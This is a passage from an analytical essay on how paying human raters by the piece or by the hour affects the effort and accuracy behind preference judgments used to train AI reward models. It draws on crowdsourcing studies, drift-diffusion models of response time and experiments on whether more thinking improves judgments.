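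Workers without a piece rate typed 22.2 fragments on average, though they would have received the same $2 for far fewer. A piece rate of one cent raised output by about 6%, and a rate of five cents raised it no further. These workers apparently had little room to work harder, at least over ten minutes.

Piece rates can have a much larger effect in a long-term job. Mao and colleagues cite Lazear's study of Safelite, a windshield installation company where productivity rose 44% after piece rates replaced hourly wages. Safelite had a policy that discouraged hasty, low-quality work.

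Fest and colleagues had expected piece rates to make workers careless, but all groups made about the same number of errors, roughly one wrong character per fragment. The expectation came from what economists call a multitask problem: when pay rewards one part of a job, such as speed, people may neglect another, such as accuracy. At five cents a fragment, a worker could earn about 12 cents a minute by typing, so lingering over an unclear letter meant earning less. Accuracy did not fall even when Fest and colleagues told about 400 more workers on piece rates that nobody would check for typing errors and that approval was automatic.

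They suggest that online workers take some pride in doing a decent job. That pride was hard to increase with praise. Telling workers beforehand how glad the researchers were to have such diligent people reduced output by about 5% and did not improve accuracy.

The result is encouraging for buyers who use piece rates, but typing differs from judging in two ways. When a typist idles, text is missing, but a rater's click looks the same with or without thought behind it. Copying a letter correctly also takes hardly longer than copying it wrongly, whereas checking a drug interaction takes many times longer than guessing. Fest and colleagues mention a field study by Hong and colleagues in which Chinese factory workers did behave as the multitask theory predicts. According to Hong and colleagues, those workers differed because their employer could not observe quality. Buyers of preference judgments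 often cannot observe it either.

Faster typists in the experiment made slightly fewer errors, probably because skilled typists are both fast and accurate. This comparison between typists doesn't show that any one of them could speed up without making more mistakes.

### Minimum and maximum times

A buyer who can't pay for a slot might keep the piece rate and require raters to spend a minimum time on each comparison. In the model, a three-minute minimum works very well if the rater can't leave the screen. Because the rater has to wait anyway, thinking costs only 2 cents a minute more than idling, so the rater thinks for the full three minutes and reaches an accuracy of 0.89. The minimum achieves nothing if the rater can do other paid work during the wait.

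Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk about minimum response times, and 41.5% said they spend the additional time on other things. On a forum, one worker described a survey with a warning that people who went too fast would be rejected. The worker finished it, then made lunch and read some text messages before submitting it.

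The 41.5% figure comes from workers' own reports, and the survey didn't measure how carefully they had worked before they started waiting. Someone who answers properly and then waits has not cheated the buyer. Of the people surveyed, 22.4% said that a buyer had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast, and for them waiting may be a reasonable precaution. But it means that the buyer's rule lengthens the recorded times without making workers think for longer. Huang and colleagues advise buyers not to reject work over its timing unless the time is humanly impossible. Mao and colleagues' minimum of five seconds per graph was close to this rule, since it was meant only to stop workers from clicking straight through.

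A maximum time has the opposite problem. One worker told Huang and colleagues how frustrating it was to work conscientiously on a task and then be unable to submit it because time had run out. Under a piece rate, that worker earns nothing for the task. If raters cannot tell in advance how long a comparison will take, those who check carefully under a strict limit risk losing their pay for it.

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, nevertheless argue for time limits, partly because time-based pay rewards workers for inflating their recorded time. They propose paying a flat rate and limiting how long people can look at the material, so that everyone spends a similar amount of time for the same money. People can still take as long as they like to enter an answer.

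Lim and colleagues tested this on 30 people, who each sorted 250 photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The photograph disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group. Average accuracy was 88% at 0.1 seconds, 98% at 1 second and 96% at 2.5 seconds. They suggest that boredom could explain the small decline at 2.5 seconds, because people had to wait for the photograph to disappear before they could answer. With ten people in each group, the decline could also be chance.

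Lim and colleagues conclude from a mood questionnaire that workers prefer shorter limits, but the statistics are unsound. They report a test statistic of 737 for a difference between the three groups. With one score from each of 30 people, that statistic can't exceed 29, so the analysis must have counted the same people many times. The participants' comments are mixed. Six of the ten people with the shortest limit complained that it was too short, and four of those with the longest said it was too slow.

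A time limit that suits dog photographs would be useless for the ibuprofen comparison. Recognising a breed takes a moment, and nobody in the experiment needed to look anything up. Lim and colleagues warn that limits of several minutes, such as those for long documents, could take away workers' freedom to pause or switch tasks.

### Unpaid time and rival ideas of fair pay

One argument for time-based pay, separate from its effect on quality, is that many people think it is fairer. *Fair compensation of crowdsourcing work* (Salminen, Kamel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two conceptions of fairness. The first is that the same output deserves the same fee, however long it takes, and the second is that pay should follow working time, so that everyone makes an acceptable hourly wage.

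Salminen and colleagues examined three Prolific surveys that paid flat fees. The researchers had set the fees by estimating how long the work would take and aiming for roughly the UK minimum wage. The estimates were often wrong. People finished one survey, estimated at fifteen minutes, in under six minutes on average and so earned about £27 an hour. A second survey with the same estimate paid £2 and took people between 5 and 56 minutes, so hourly pay ranged from about £22 for the fastest person to about £2 for the slowest. Across all three surveys, about a quarter of participants, all of whom had passed the attention checks, earned less than the minimum wage.

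A flat fee gives the lowest hourly pay to whoever takes longest. That may well be the most careful rater, but it may also be someone with poor eyesight or someone who stopped for lunch. Time-based pay doesn't distinguish among the three either, but it pays them all more for taking longer. A buyer who cares about fairness can accept that more easily than one who wants only good judgments, because the careful rater and the one with poor eyesight have a claim to the money even if their answers are no better.

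One compromise is to pay a flat fee and top up the pay of people who took longer than expected. Fair Work, a system by Whiting and colleagues, does this using workers' own reports of their time. Salminen and colleagues object that this gives workers a financial reason to exaggerate or slow down. Honest reports may also be too high. According to Huang and colleagues, Whiting and colleagues found that workers tend to overestimate their time by 38%.

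An hourly rate also depends on which minutes count. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser extension to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. This was partly because workers spent nearly a third of the recorded hours on tasks they accepted but never submitted, which paid nothing. Time between tasks mattered less, and rejected work accounted for under 1% of the hours on tasks whose outcome was known.

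The figure for unsubmitted tasks may be too high. Half of them lasted under half a minute, but the average was more than six minutes, so a small number of very long ones must account for most of the hours. Some of those could be browser tabs workers had left open. Even when Hara and colleagues ignored all unpaid time, their estimate of the median hourly wage rose only to $3.18.

Data workers paid by the hour also have unpaid time. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with the survey's median of 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour who waits another eight hours unpaid earns about $11.75 an hour overall. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers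 in the Global South were unpaid for 34% of the time they spent on their platform. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AlgorithmWatch that workers generally also have to train themselves in their own time.

Unpaid waiting changes raters' incentive to think, and the direction of the change depends on how they are paid. A piece-rate rater with no other task available loses no income by thinking longer, and in the model would think for 3.2 minutes, the same as a rater in a paid slot. But if raters are competing for a limited batch, saving a minute becomes more valuable. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents said that extremely high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them all. An hourly rater whose pay stops when the queue is empty has a reason to prolong the final task, but earns the same whether they spend the extra minutes thinking or just leave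 the comparison open on the screen.

### Hourly contracts at data-labelling firms

Some companies that sell human data to AI developers now favour hourly pay. Mercor, which recruits contractors for this work, recommends it to customers, at least at the start of a project, and says that many of the top AI labs it works with have adopted it. Mercor warns in its guide that people on piece rates rush and pick the easy tasks, which leaves the customer with too few hard ones. That would be a serious loss in preference data, because careful checking is most likely to change the answer on hard comparisons.

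Mercor is a vendor and gives no measurements to support these claims. It charges customers a fixed percentage of what contractors earn, so it makes more money when contractors are paid for more hours. Some of its reasons don't depend on premise 2. Instructions for rating AI answers change often, and each change alters how long a task takes. A customer who pays by the task then has to negotiate a new price, which can take weeks, while one who pays by the hour can just change the instructions.

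Mercor concedes that people on hourly pay have no incentive to be efficient. Its suggested remedies include hiring experts, whom it expects to be less likely to cheat for a little extra money, monitoring how long each person takes, and limiting the paid time for each task. In the model, a rater with a two-minute limit thinks for the full two minutes and then moves on, which gives an accuracy of 0.82 for a fifth of the paid time in the ten-minute slot. But a real buyer has to set the limit without knowing how hard each comparison is, and Mercor acknowledges that a limit discourages people from taking on complex tasks.

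Monitoring can also bring back the pressure to hurry. If a manager questions anyone who is much slower than average, raters who are slow because they check every claim will be questioned along with those who aren't working. Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of people doing this kind of work for a feature in *The Verge*, quoted by Longreads. Dzieza writes that they can make decent money if they are fast and lucky, have the right expertise and satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Raters who don't know how they are measured may reasonably assume that slow work counts against them.

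Mercor also requires contractors to install time-tracking software, according to *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI to Do Their Old Jobs* (Tangermann, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. A Mercor spokeswoman told the newspaper that the software is meant to ensure contractors aren't cutting corners, and that some had been caught using AI to rate the output of AI models. A rater who does this can look busy for the whole paid hour, while the buyer pays human wages for an AI's judgment that it could have bought directly for much less.

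Hourly rates for such work vary widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs found that for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the best-paying platform, Surge AI, advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying, Volga Partners, $24. In the model, a rater on $300 has no more reason to think instead of idling than a rater on $24. The wage does matter if raters can lose the contract for idling, but that threat only discourages idling the buyer can detect, and watching someone look at two answers on a screen doesn't show whether they are thinking about them.

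## What recorded time says about thinking

A buyer can log how long a rater takes over each comparison at almost no cost. Premise 3 is that this time shows how much the rater thought. If so, the buyer of the ibuprofen comparison could trust the ten-minute judgments and discount the ten-second ones without knowing anything about drugs.

Much of that time is spent reading. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) asked crowd workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. Workers had to click a button before the answer options appeared, so the researchers could separate reading from choosing. A comparison took 34 seconds on average, with less than two seconds after the click, presumably because workers had already made up their minds while reading. Nobody could tell from such a log whether a person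 read slowly or read quickly and then weighed the two pages.

### Time and accuracy

When the right answers are known, researchers can check whether slower workers are more accurate. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) analysed judgments from 25 Mechanical Turk workers in India and 74 in the United States. The workers were paid one cent per judgment to decide whether a web link matched a name in a news article. In both countries, very fast and very slow judgments were less accurate. The most accurate judgments took between 80 and 1,500 seconds in the United States and between 80 and 600 seconds in India.

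This pattern did not hold for every name. Venanzi and colleagues looked separately at the 13 correct links that had enough judgments to compare. Workers who took longer were clearly more accurate on three links and clearly less accurate on two, with no clear trend on the other eight. Each link had only a little over ten judgments, but chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one clear trend among the 13.

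The difficulty of the name probably explains some of the variation. "Southern Avenue" is ambiguous, so a worker may have to open the link to judge it. "Switzerland" is easy to recognise from the web address. The Indian workers' most precise judgments of it took between 5 and 20 seconds, so a buyer who discarded everything under 80 seconds would have lost them.

Venanzi and colleagues estimated a plausible range of times for each link and treated judgments outside that range as probable guesses. Their method classified links up to 11% more accurately than methods that did not use time. But it needs several judgments of each item, and buyers of preference data often collect only one per comparison.

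*Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) found a weaker relationship. The researchers hired 674 American workers to watch short videos of household activities and tick the activities that occurred. Time had a correlation of 0.227 with recall (the share of the activities present that a worker ticked) and 0.036 with precision (the share of ticks that were right). Time therefore explained about 5% of the variation in recall and almost none of the variation in precision. People who spend longer on a list of questions may notice more, but that doesn't make each tick more reliable. The researchers thought the trend was too slight to use.

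Checking an answer for mistakes may be similar. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The correlation between time and accuracy was below 0.04. But when the researchers divided people into four groups by speed and adjusted for characteristics such as age, the slower groups were more accurate. The slower groups caught more of the wrong figures, though they also rejected more of the right ones. These results are compatible because a few people who leave a page open for a very long time can hide a modest trend in a simple correlation.

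A lack of knowledge seems to have limited how much spending more time could help. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

Researchers have less evidence to work with when there are no known correct answers. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and agreement between the students fell sharply. However, most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high, and the largest drop in agreement came after speed had levelled off. The students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

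Extreme times are more useful as a warning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two people scored each AI answer, and their scores differed by more than two points in 8% of cases. Those cases often involved a scorer who had very quickly given several answers the same score or had taken more than 1,000 seconds.

A fast rater may be a fast reader. Annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared pairs of 500-word stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the ratings of one especially fast annotator, a professional reader, partly because removing them changed the results by no more than 1.9 points. A change that small is weak evidence that the annotator rated carefully. If five of six annotators preferred one system's stories 60% of the time and the sixth clicked at random, removing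 the sixth would change the overall figure by only 1.7 points.

### Why near-ties take longest

People also slow down when two options seem equally good, which is part of the difficulty. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both what people choose and how long they take, accounts for this.

In this model, a rater reads the two answers and then accumulates evidence about them. The running total starts at zero, rises with evidence for answer A and falls with evidence for answer B. It moves at a steady average rate, called the drift, equal to the difference in value the rater perceives between the answers. Random noise also pushes it up and down. The rater chooses A if the total reaches a threshold and B if it falls equally far below zero. Cautious raters have a higher threshold because they want more evidence before they decide.

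Write v for the drift, h for the threshold and P for the probability of choosing the answer that the drift favours. If the noise has a standard size of 1, then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2hv))

average decision time = (h / v) × (2P − 1)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a lead of 2hv points. The table gives results for two thresholds, in arbitrary units of time.

| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
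|---|---|---|
| Clear difference (drift 2) | time 0.48, 98% correct | time 1.0, over 99.9% correct |
| Near-tie (drift 0.1) | time 1.0, 55% correct | time 3.9, 60% correct |

With a strong drift, the total soon reaches the threshold for the correct answer. In a near-tie, the total moves back and forth, and noise largely determines which threshold it reaches. A rater with a threshold of 1 therefore takes twice as long on the near-tie and is right only slightly more than half the time.

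A cautious rater facing a clear difference takes the same average time, 1.0, as a less cautious rater facing a near-tie. A buyer who sees only that time cannot tell whether the rater was careful or the comparison was hard.

"Correct" in the table means that the choice matches the rater's perception, which may itself be wrong. A rater impressed by the friendly layout of the dangerous ibuprofen answer has a strong drift towards it and will choose it quickly and consistently. Looking up the drug interaction could reverse the drift. The basic model keeps the drift constant, so it is a better description of someone weighing impressions than of someone doing ten minutes of research.

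### What a paid minute buys

Under time-based pay, the rater with a threshold of 1 earns about twice as much for the near-tie as for the clear comparison, and the buyer learns much less about which answer is better. A single judgment of the clear comparison is right 98% of the time. The buyer would need more than 160 judgments of the near-tie for the majority to be right 90% of the time, and these would cost over 300 times as much as the single judgment of the clear comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, likewise warn that comparisons with weak preferences take longer and may yield less information for the same resources.

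The buyer may still want raters to spend time on hard cases. If two answers are equally good, it hardly matters which one wins, but answers can also seem equal because the rater doesn't know enough. A rater who has never heard of lisinopril can't yet see the large difference between the ibuprofen answers. A few more minutes could help a lot here, provided the rater uses them to find out more.

Near-ties are also useful for training a reward model, which has to learn how far apart two answers are as well as which is better. In a clear comparison, raters nearly always choose the better answer, whether it is much better or overwhelmingly better, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. In Li and colleagues' analysis, with a threshold of 1, the information that one choice carries about the gap is 4P(1 − P). This is 0.99 for the near-tie and 0.07 for the clear comparison, so the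 near-tie gives 14 times as much information about the gap and takes only twice as long.

Decision times can supply some of the information missing from clear comparisons. In the model, if the buyer uses both the time and the choice, the information about the gap equals the average decision time, which is 0.48 for the clear comparison and 1.0 for the near-tie. Each paid minute of decision time would then provide the same amount of information about the gap in either comparison. This holds only if the recorded time is the time the rater needed to decide.

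### Speed as a sign of strong preference

In the drift-diffusion model, a ten-second click suggests that the rater strongly preferred one answer, though a buyer looking for careless work will be suspicious of it. There is good evidence for the link between speed and preference. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* notes that people decide faster as their preference gets stronger in many kinds of choice. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* warns against treating quick choices as intuitive and slow ones as deliberate. It found that selfish and generous choices took equally long after accounting for strength of preference.

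Several recent methods use this connection to learn more from each comparison. Li and colleagues score choosing A as +1 and B as −1, then divide the average score by the average decision time. In the table's first column, this gives 0.96 / 0.48 = 2 for the clear difference and 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1 for the near-tie, which are the original drifts. In simulations based on three sets of real human choices, this method identified a person's favourite option more reliably than using choices alone.

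*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the approach to the more complicated reward models that developers use. The method worked well on pairs of AI-generated images, but the researchers had simulated both the choices and the response times with a drift-diffusion model, so the data were bound to suit the method. They also note that the time people need to read a text may depend on the text.

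Times recorded in real chatbot comparisons have been less helpful. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ranked each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trained a reward model to predict larger gaps between the two responses' scores in the faster ones. This helped with simulated times, but not with the recorded times in MultiPref, a set of comparisons by 227 crowd workers. Agreement between raters was a better guide to how strong a preference was, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate test by three percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were uninformative because MultiPref's raters had to answer further questions and justify their choices.

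*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of anonymous raters who disagree. Suppose eight in ten raters mildly prefer a friendly answer (drift 0.5), while the other two strongly prefer a plain one (drift 3). With a threshold of 1, the friendly answer wins 59% of the votes, even though the average preference slightly favours the plain one. The raters with strong preferences decide in about a third of the time the others take, so the method gives their choices more weight.

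The researchers tested the method on 98 people's real choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With enough data, its estimate was closer to the average of the individual preferences than an estimate from choices alone, though both were very close.

### What paying for time would do to the signal

Echenique and colleagues describe response times as essentially free to record. But once pay depends on those times, raters have a reason to change them. Suppose a rater with a clear preference decides after 0.48 units of time, then waits until 1.0 to click. Li and colleagues' calculation would then give a strength of 0.96 instead of 2. If the rater instead responds to the pay by becoming more careful, and the threshold rises from 1 to 2, the average time rises to 1.0 and the estimated strength falls to 1. The buyer would see a weaker preference in both cases, although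 the rater's view of the answers had not changed.

This would not matter much if every rater's threshold rose equally, because the estimates would all shrink in proportion. Echenique and colleagues assume that raters share one threshold, but acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. Paying by the minute would probably increase that variation, since some raters would use the time to think, others would take longer without thinking more, and others would work as before.

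Kaufmann and colleagues compare each rater's times only with that rater's other times, which gives some protection against raters who pad their times. Adding five seconds to every comparison doesn't change the order from fastest to slowest. But if a rater waits until a full minute has passed each time, all the comparisons that needed less than a minute appear to have taken the same time.

An experiment in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* comes close to testing this. People chose between two options that affected themselves and others. They chose faster when their preferences were stronger, whether they had unlimited time or had to hurry. When they had to wait ten seconds before answering, the relationship was much weaker and no longer statistically significant. The researchers explain that many people had probably decided before the ten seconds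 were up, which hid their true decision times. A minimum time per comparison would hide decision times in a buyer's records in the same way.

Piece rates create the opposite error. A rater who hurries through the ibuprofen comparison and picks the better-looking answer appears to have a strong preference for it. A method that gives fast choices more weight would then increase the influence of the least careful judgments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to get from crowd workers, whose attention varies.

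Practice would distort response times even if pay did not. In *Influence of learning strategy on response time during complex value-based learning*, people responded steadily faster as the experiment went on. A buyer who ignored this would take the faster responses as a sign that raters' preferences were getting stronger.

### Other traces of effort

Buyers can record other signals besides time, and each additional one rules out some careless behaviour. But raters who know a signal is being recorded can usually produce it without thinking about the task.

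If a warning about kidney damage is at the bottom of a long answer and a rater never scrolled that far, the rater can't have read it. But scrolling to the bottom takes only a second and doesn't show that the rater read the text. Hui and Berberich's interface required workers to go through the documents before they could click the button to judge. This prevents workers from skipping a step, but they can still click through without reading.

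A rater who opens a linked page about drug interactions has at least had the chance to check the claim. But a rater can open the page without reading it, and a pharmacist might not need to open it at all. As with "Switzerland" and "Southern Avenue", a missing click means more on some items than on others.

A specific written reason, such as "B mentions the kidney risk and A does not", is better evidence because the buyer can check it against the answers. Inventing one used to take some effort, but a rater can now have an AI write a plausible reason in seconds. Mercor has caught contractors using AI to do their rating.

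Asking raters to write can also change their judgments. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, but didn't have to do anything more when they accepted one. They marked fewer figures as wrong than participants who didn't have to type anything, and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall. A buyer who asked for a reason only when a rater chose the shorter answer could expect fewer votes for shorter answers. Requiring a reason for either choice would avoid that bias, but would add writing time to the recorded time.

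Abdulmumin and colleagues counted how often a student gave the same label several times in a row. For two of the three students, these runs grew longer in the later batches, where agreement was lowest. The researchers interpret this as labelling on autopilot, though runs also lengthen when a batch contains more tweets of one kind. Buyers of comparisons can reduce that problem by randomising which answer appears on the left. Ten comparisons in a row would then have about a 1 in 500 chance of all favouring the same side. A careless rater can still avoid suspicion by clicking left and right in an irregular order.

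Li and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable times. Eye-tracking would be harder to fake because raters would have to look at the right parts of the text, but it wouldn't show whether they understood what they read.

It is safer to use traces to decide whose work to inspect than to set pay. Sigurdsson and colleagues used unusual times, among other signs, to choose whose work to examine by hand. They paid for everything done without clear malice, but barred workers who did poorly from further tasks of that kind. A worker who guessed that speed attracted attention would still have had a reason to slow down, but would not have earned more by waiting.

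## Whether more thought gives better judgments

Even if a buyer knew that one rater had thought about the ibuprofen comparison for ten minutes and another for ten seconds, the longer judgment would be worth paying more for only if it were likely to be better (premise 4). For questions with right answers, researchers can test this by giving people a reason or an opportunity to think longer and counting correct answers.

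### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues used unusually large bonuses to make people think. They asked 1,236 university students in Nairobi four questions each. The first two carried no bonus. For the last two, they chose one at random and paid a bonus if the student had answered it correctly. The bonus was either $1.30 or $130, depending on the session, and the larger sum was more than the median student's monthly income.

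The questions tested for four well-known errors. One question came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people reconsider a tempting first answer. It asked for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5.

In another question, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of women without cancer. Students had to give the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Among 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so the answer is 8 in 103, or 7.8%. People usually answer far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. The third task was to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, and the fourth was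 to estimate a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number.

Students spent no longer on questions with a $1.30 bonus than on questions with none. Raising the bonus from $1.30 to $130 increased the time they spent by 39%, an average of 72 seconds per question.

| Task | Extra seconds with the $130 bonus | Right with $1.30 | Right with $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 56 | 38% | 48% |
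| Rare events, given as percentages | 142 | 11% | 8% |
| Rare events, given as counts with a diagram | 191 | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 52 | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, about under-age drinking | 29 | 59% | 62% |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. On the estimation task, the arbitrary number influenced students just as much when $130 was at stake. Error rates with the large bonus still ranged from about 40% to 90%. The data rule out a gain of more than three or four percentage points on the two abstract tasks, but a gain of 14 to 18 points remains possible on the more familiar versions.

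Within each level of pay, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. This comparison may understate the value of time, because people also take longer when they are stuck. But the randomised comparison also shows little benefit for most of the tasks. Enke and colleagues conclude that people often need "the right way of looking at the problem", which extra effort does not easily provide. The bat-and-ball question is an exception because anyone who checks the tempting answer can see that it is wrong. *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) makes the related argument that survey research too often blames poor answers on low motivation and neglects cognitive ability.

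Experts expected bonuses to improve performance more than they did. Enke and colleagues showed 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students the results without a bonus and offered $100 for the best forecast of the results with a small and a large bonus. On average, the forecasters expected performance to rise by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. A buyer who relies on intuition will probably also overestimate how much bonuses help.

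Preference raters have one advantage over these students, because they only have to recognise the better argument rather than find it themselves. But if one AI answer gives 7.8% and explains the calculation while another gives 80%, a rater who doesn't understand the explanation could study both answers for a long time and still choose the wrong one.

### Up to eight minutes on a political claim

Raters can also look things up, which gives them information they couldn't get by thinking harder. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment from the Ought project on quick and slow judgments. In one task, volunteers judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and they could search the web. In a second task, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether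 a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They were not allowed to search in the second task because searching would have made it trivial.

Each person gave a probability for each question three times. For the political statements, they had 30 seconds for a fast judgment, another 90 seconds to revise it, and a further six minutes for a slow one. The three periods in the estimation task were 15, 60 and 180 seconds. The researchers collected about 26,500 judgments in total.

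Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had hoped. Many questions were so easy that people answered them confidently at once, while others were so hard that people stayed near 50%. People could also stop early, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds.

The slow judgments were also overconfident. The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the truth, so calling a true statement 80% likely scores 0.04 and calling a false one 80% likely scores 0.64. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The published results imply that the slow judgments in the test data scored 0.22 on estimation and 0.24 on political statements, hardly better than always answering 50%. The answers leaned towards the truth, but people were far too sure of them. If their accuracy had matched their confidence, they would have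 scored about 0.11. As people took more time, their answers generally moved away from 50%, sometimes in the wrong direction.

Professional fact-checkers' verdicts served as the correct answers for political statements, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Still, a buyer should not take a rater's greater confidence after eight minutes as proof of a better judgment.

Evans and colleagues used volunteers because, in a pilot on Mechanical Turk, they struggled to find a payment scheme that encouraged honest effort. They wanted to discourage workers from answering 50% to everything, which takes no thought, and from cheating by looking up the quantities. Any reward for accuracy makes looking up the answers more tempting. The buyer of the ibuprofen comparison wants raters to look up the answer, so that buyer only has to discourage answers given without thought.

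For future experiments, the researchers recommend tasks in which a little more work produces a slightly better answer. They expect that, unless the pay is high, people will avoid extra work that is unlikely to help. If they are right, a buyer would gain most from paying for time on comparisons of moderate difficulty, where the answer isn't immediately obvious but a rater can make progress.

### Making people wait

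Stopping people from answering quickly is a cheaper way to get them to spend longer on their judgments. Kapelner and Chandler tried this on Mechanical Turk in 2010. Some workers had to wait before they could continue, while others waited equally long as the words of the survey faded in at 250 a minute. According to the summary in *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down* (Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues, 2014), both delays improved the answers but also made more people quit, and the fading text had the larger effect on both quality and dropout.

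Revilla and colleagues tried the same idea with members of an online panel in Mexico. They tested a timer, fading text, and a page that revealed the question, the answer options and the button one after another. In each group, 200 to 250 people finished. The median survey time rose from about 22 minutes to between 33 and 39.

The improvements were modest and uneven. In the groups that took no reading test beforehand, the timer raised the share of people who passed a hidden attention check from 24% to 34%. About 10% of people with no delay gave the same answer to every item in at least one grid, compared with 3% of those who saw fading text. The delays did not reduce nonsense answers to open questions, and two of the delayed groups gave more of them on one question.

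The delays also annoyed people. In the delayed groups, 29% to 41% complained about speed, compared with 5% to 8% in the groups without a delay. In half of the groups, people first took a reading test that set their own pace, which for most was below 250 words a minute. With the timer set to that slower pace, 47% abandoned the survey, compared with 30% of the matching group without a delay. The people who remained may have been more patient to begin with, which could explain part of the apparent improvement. Neither gradual display noticeably increased dropout, contrary to what Kapelner and Chandler had found for fading text.

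A delay can easily change the task itself. The attention check asked people to tick extra boxes in a complicated grid. In the two gradual displays, the next column appeared as soon as someone ticked one box, which suggested that one was enough, and only 3% to 8% of people passed.

These measures mostly detect people who aren't reading. A delay is useful if it gets a rater to read both ibuprofen answers, but the rater may still not check the claims and, as with other minimum times, may do something else while waiting. The gain is similar to that on the bat-and-ball question, where slowing down helps people who would otherwise give the first answer that occurs to them. Other methods may achieve some of this without making careful people wait. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites studies in which warnings about answering too fast, reminders to read carefully and promises to answer conscientiously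 improved survey answers.

### Uncovering a preference or building one

When raters judge which of two condolence letters is kinder, nobody can score them by counting correct answers, so whether more thought helps depends partly on what thinking does to a preference. On one view, the rater already has values that favour one letter, and reflection uncovers them by correcting for haste or a passing mood. On the other, the rater has no settled preference and builds one from whatever reasons come to mind, so longer thought may change the preference without making it truer.

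Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence for the second view in an argument about AI training data. In one well-known result, people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher score when rating them separately. In another, people chose differently depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

They also describe a theory by the political scientist John Zaller that helps to compare the two views. Zaller argues that people hold many considerations about a political topic, some on each side, and answer from the ones that are prominent at the time. To apply a simple version to the letters, suppose 60% of a rater's considerations favour the plainer letter, and each time the rater draws some of them at random and goes with the majority.

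| Considerations drawn | Chance of choosing the plainer letter | Chance of the same choice on two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 9 | 73% | 61% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |

Here, reflection helps the rater find the overall balance of considerations. As the rater draws more of them, the choice matches that balance more reliably and becomes more stable.

But thinking hard may bring up a different set of considerations. The plainer letter might be kinder in a way that is hard to explain, while the longer one has features that are easy to list. Suppose only 40% of the considerations the rater can put into words favour the plainer letter. If the rater draws 25 of those, the chance of choosing the plainer letter falls to 15%. The choice is as stable as before, at 74%, but the rater now usually chooses the longer letter.

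### Jam, courses and posters

Several experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson suggest that more thought can make judgments worse. In one, reported in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than the other students did. *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching summary from JoVE, describes the other students' preferences as very similar to the experts'.

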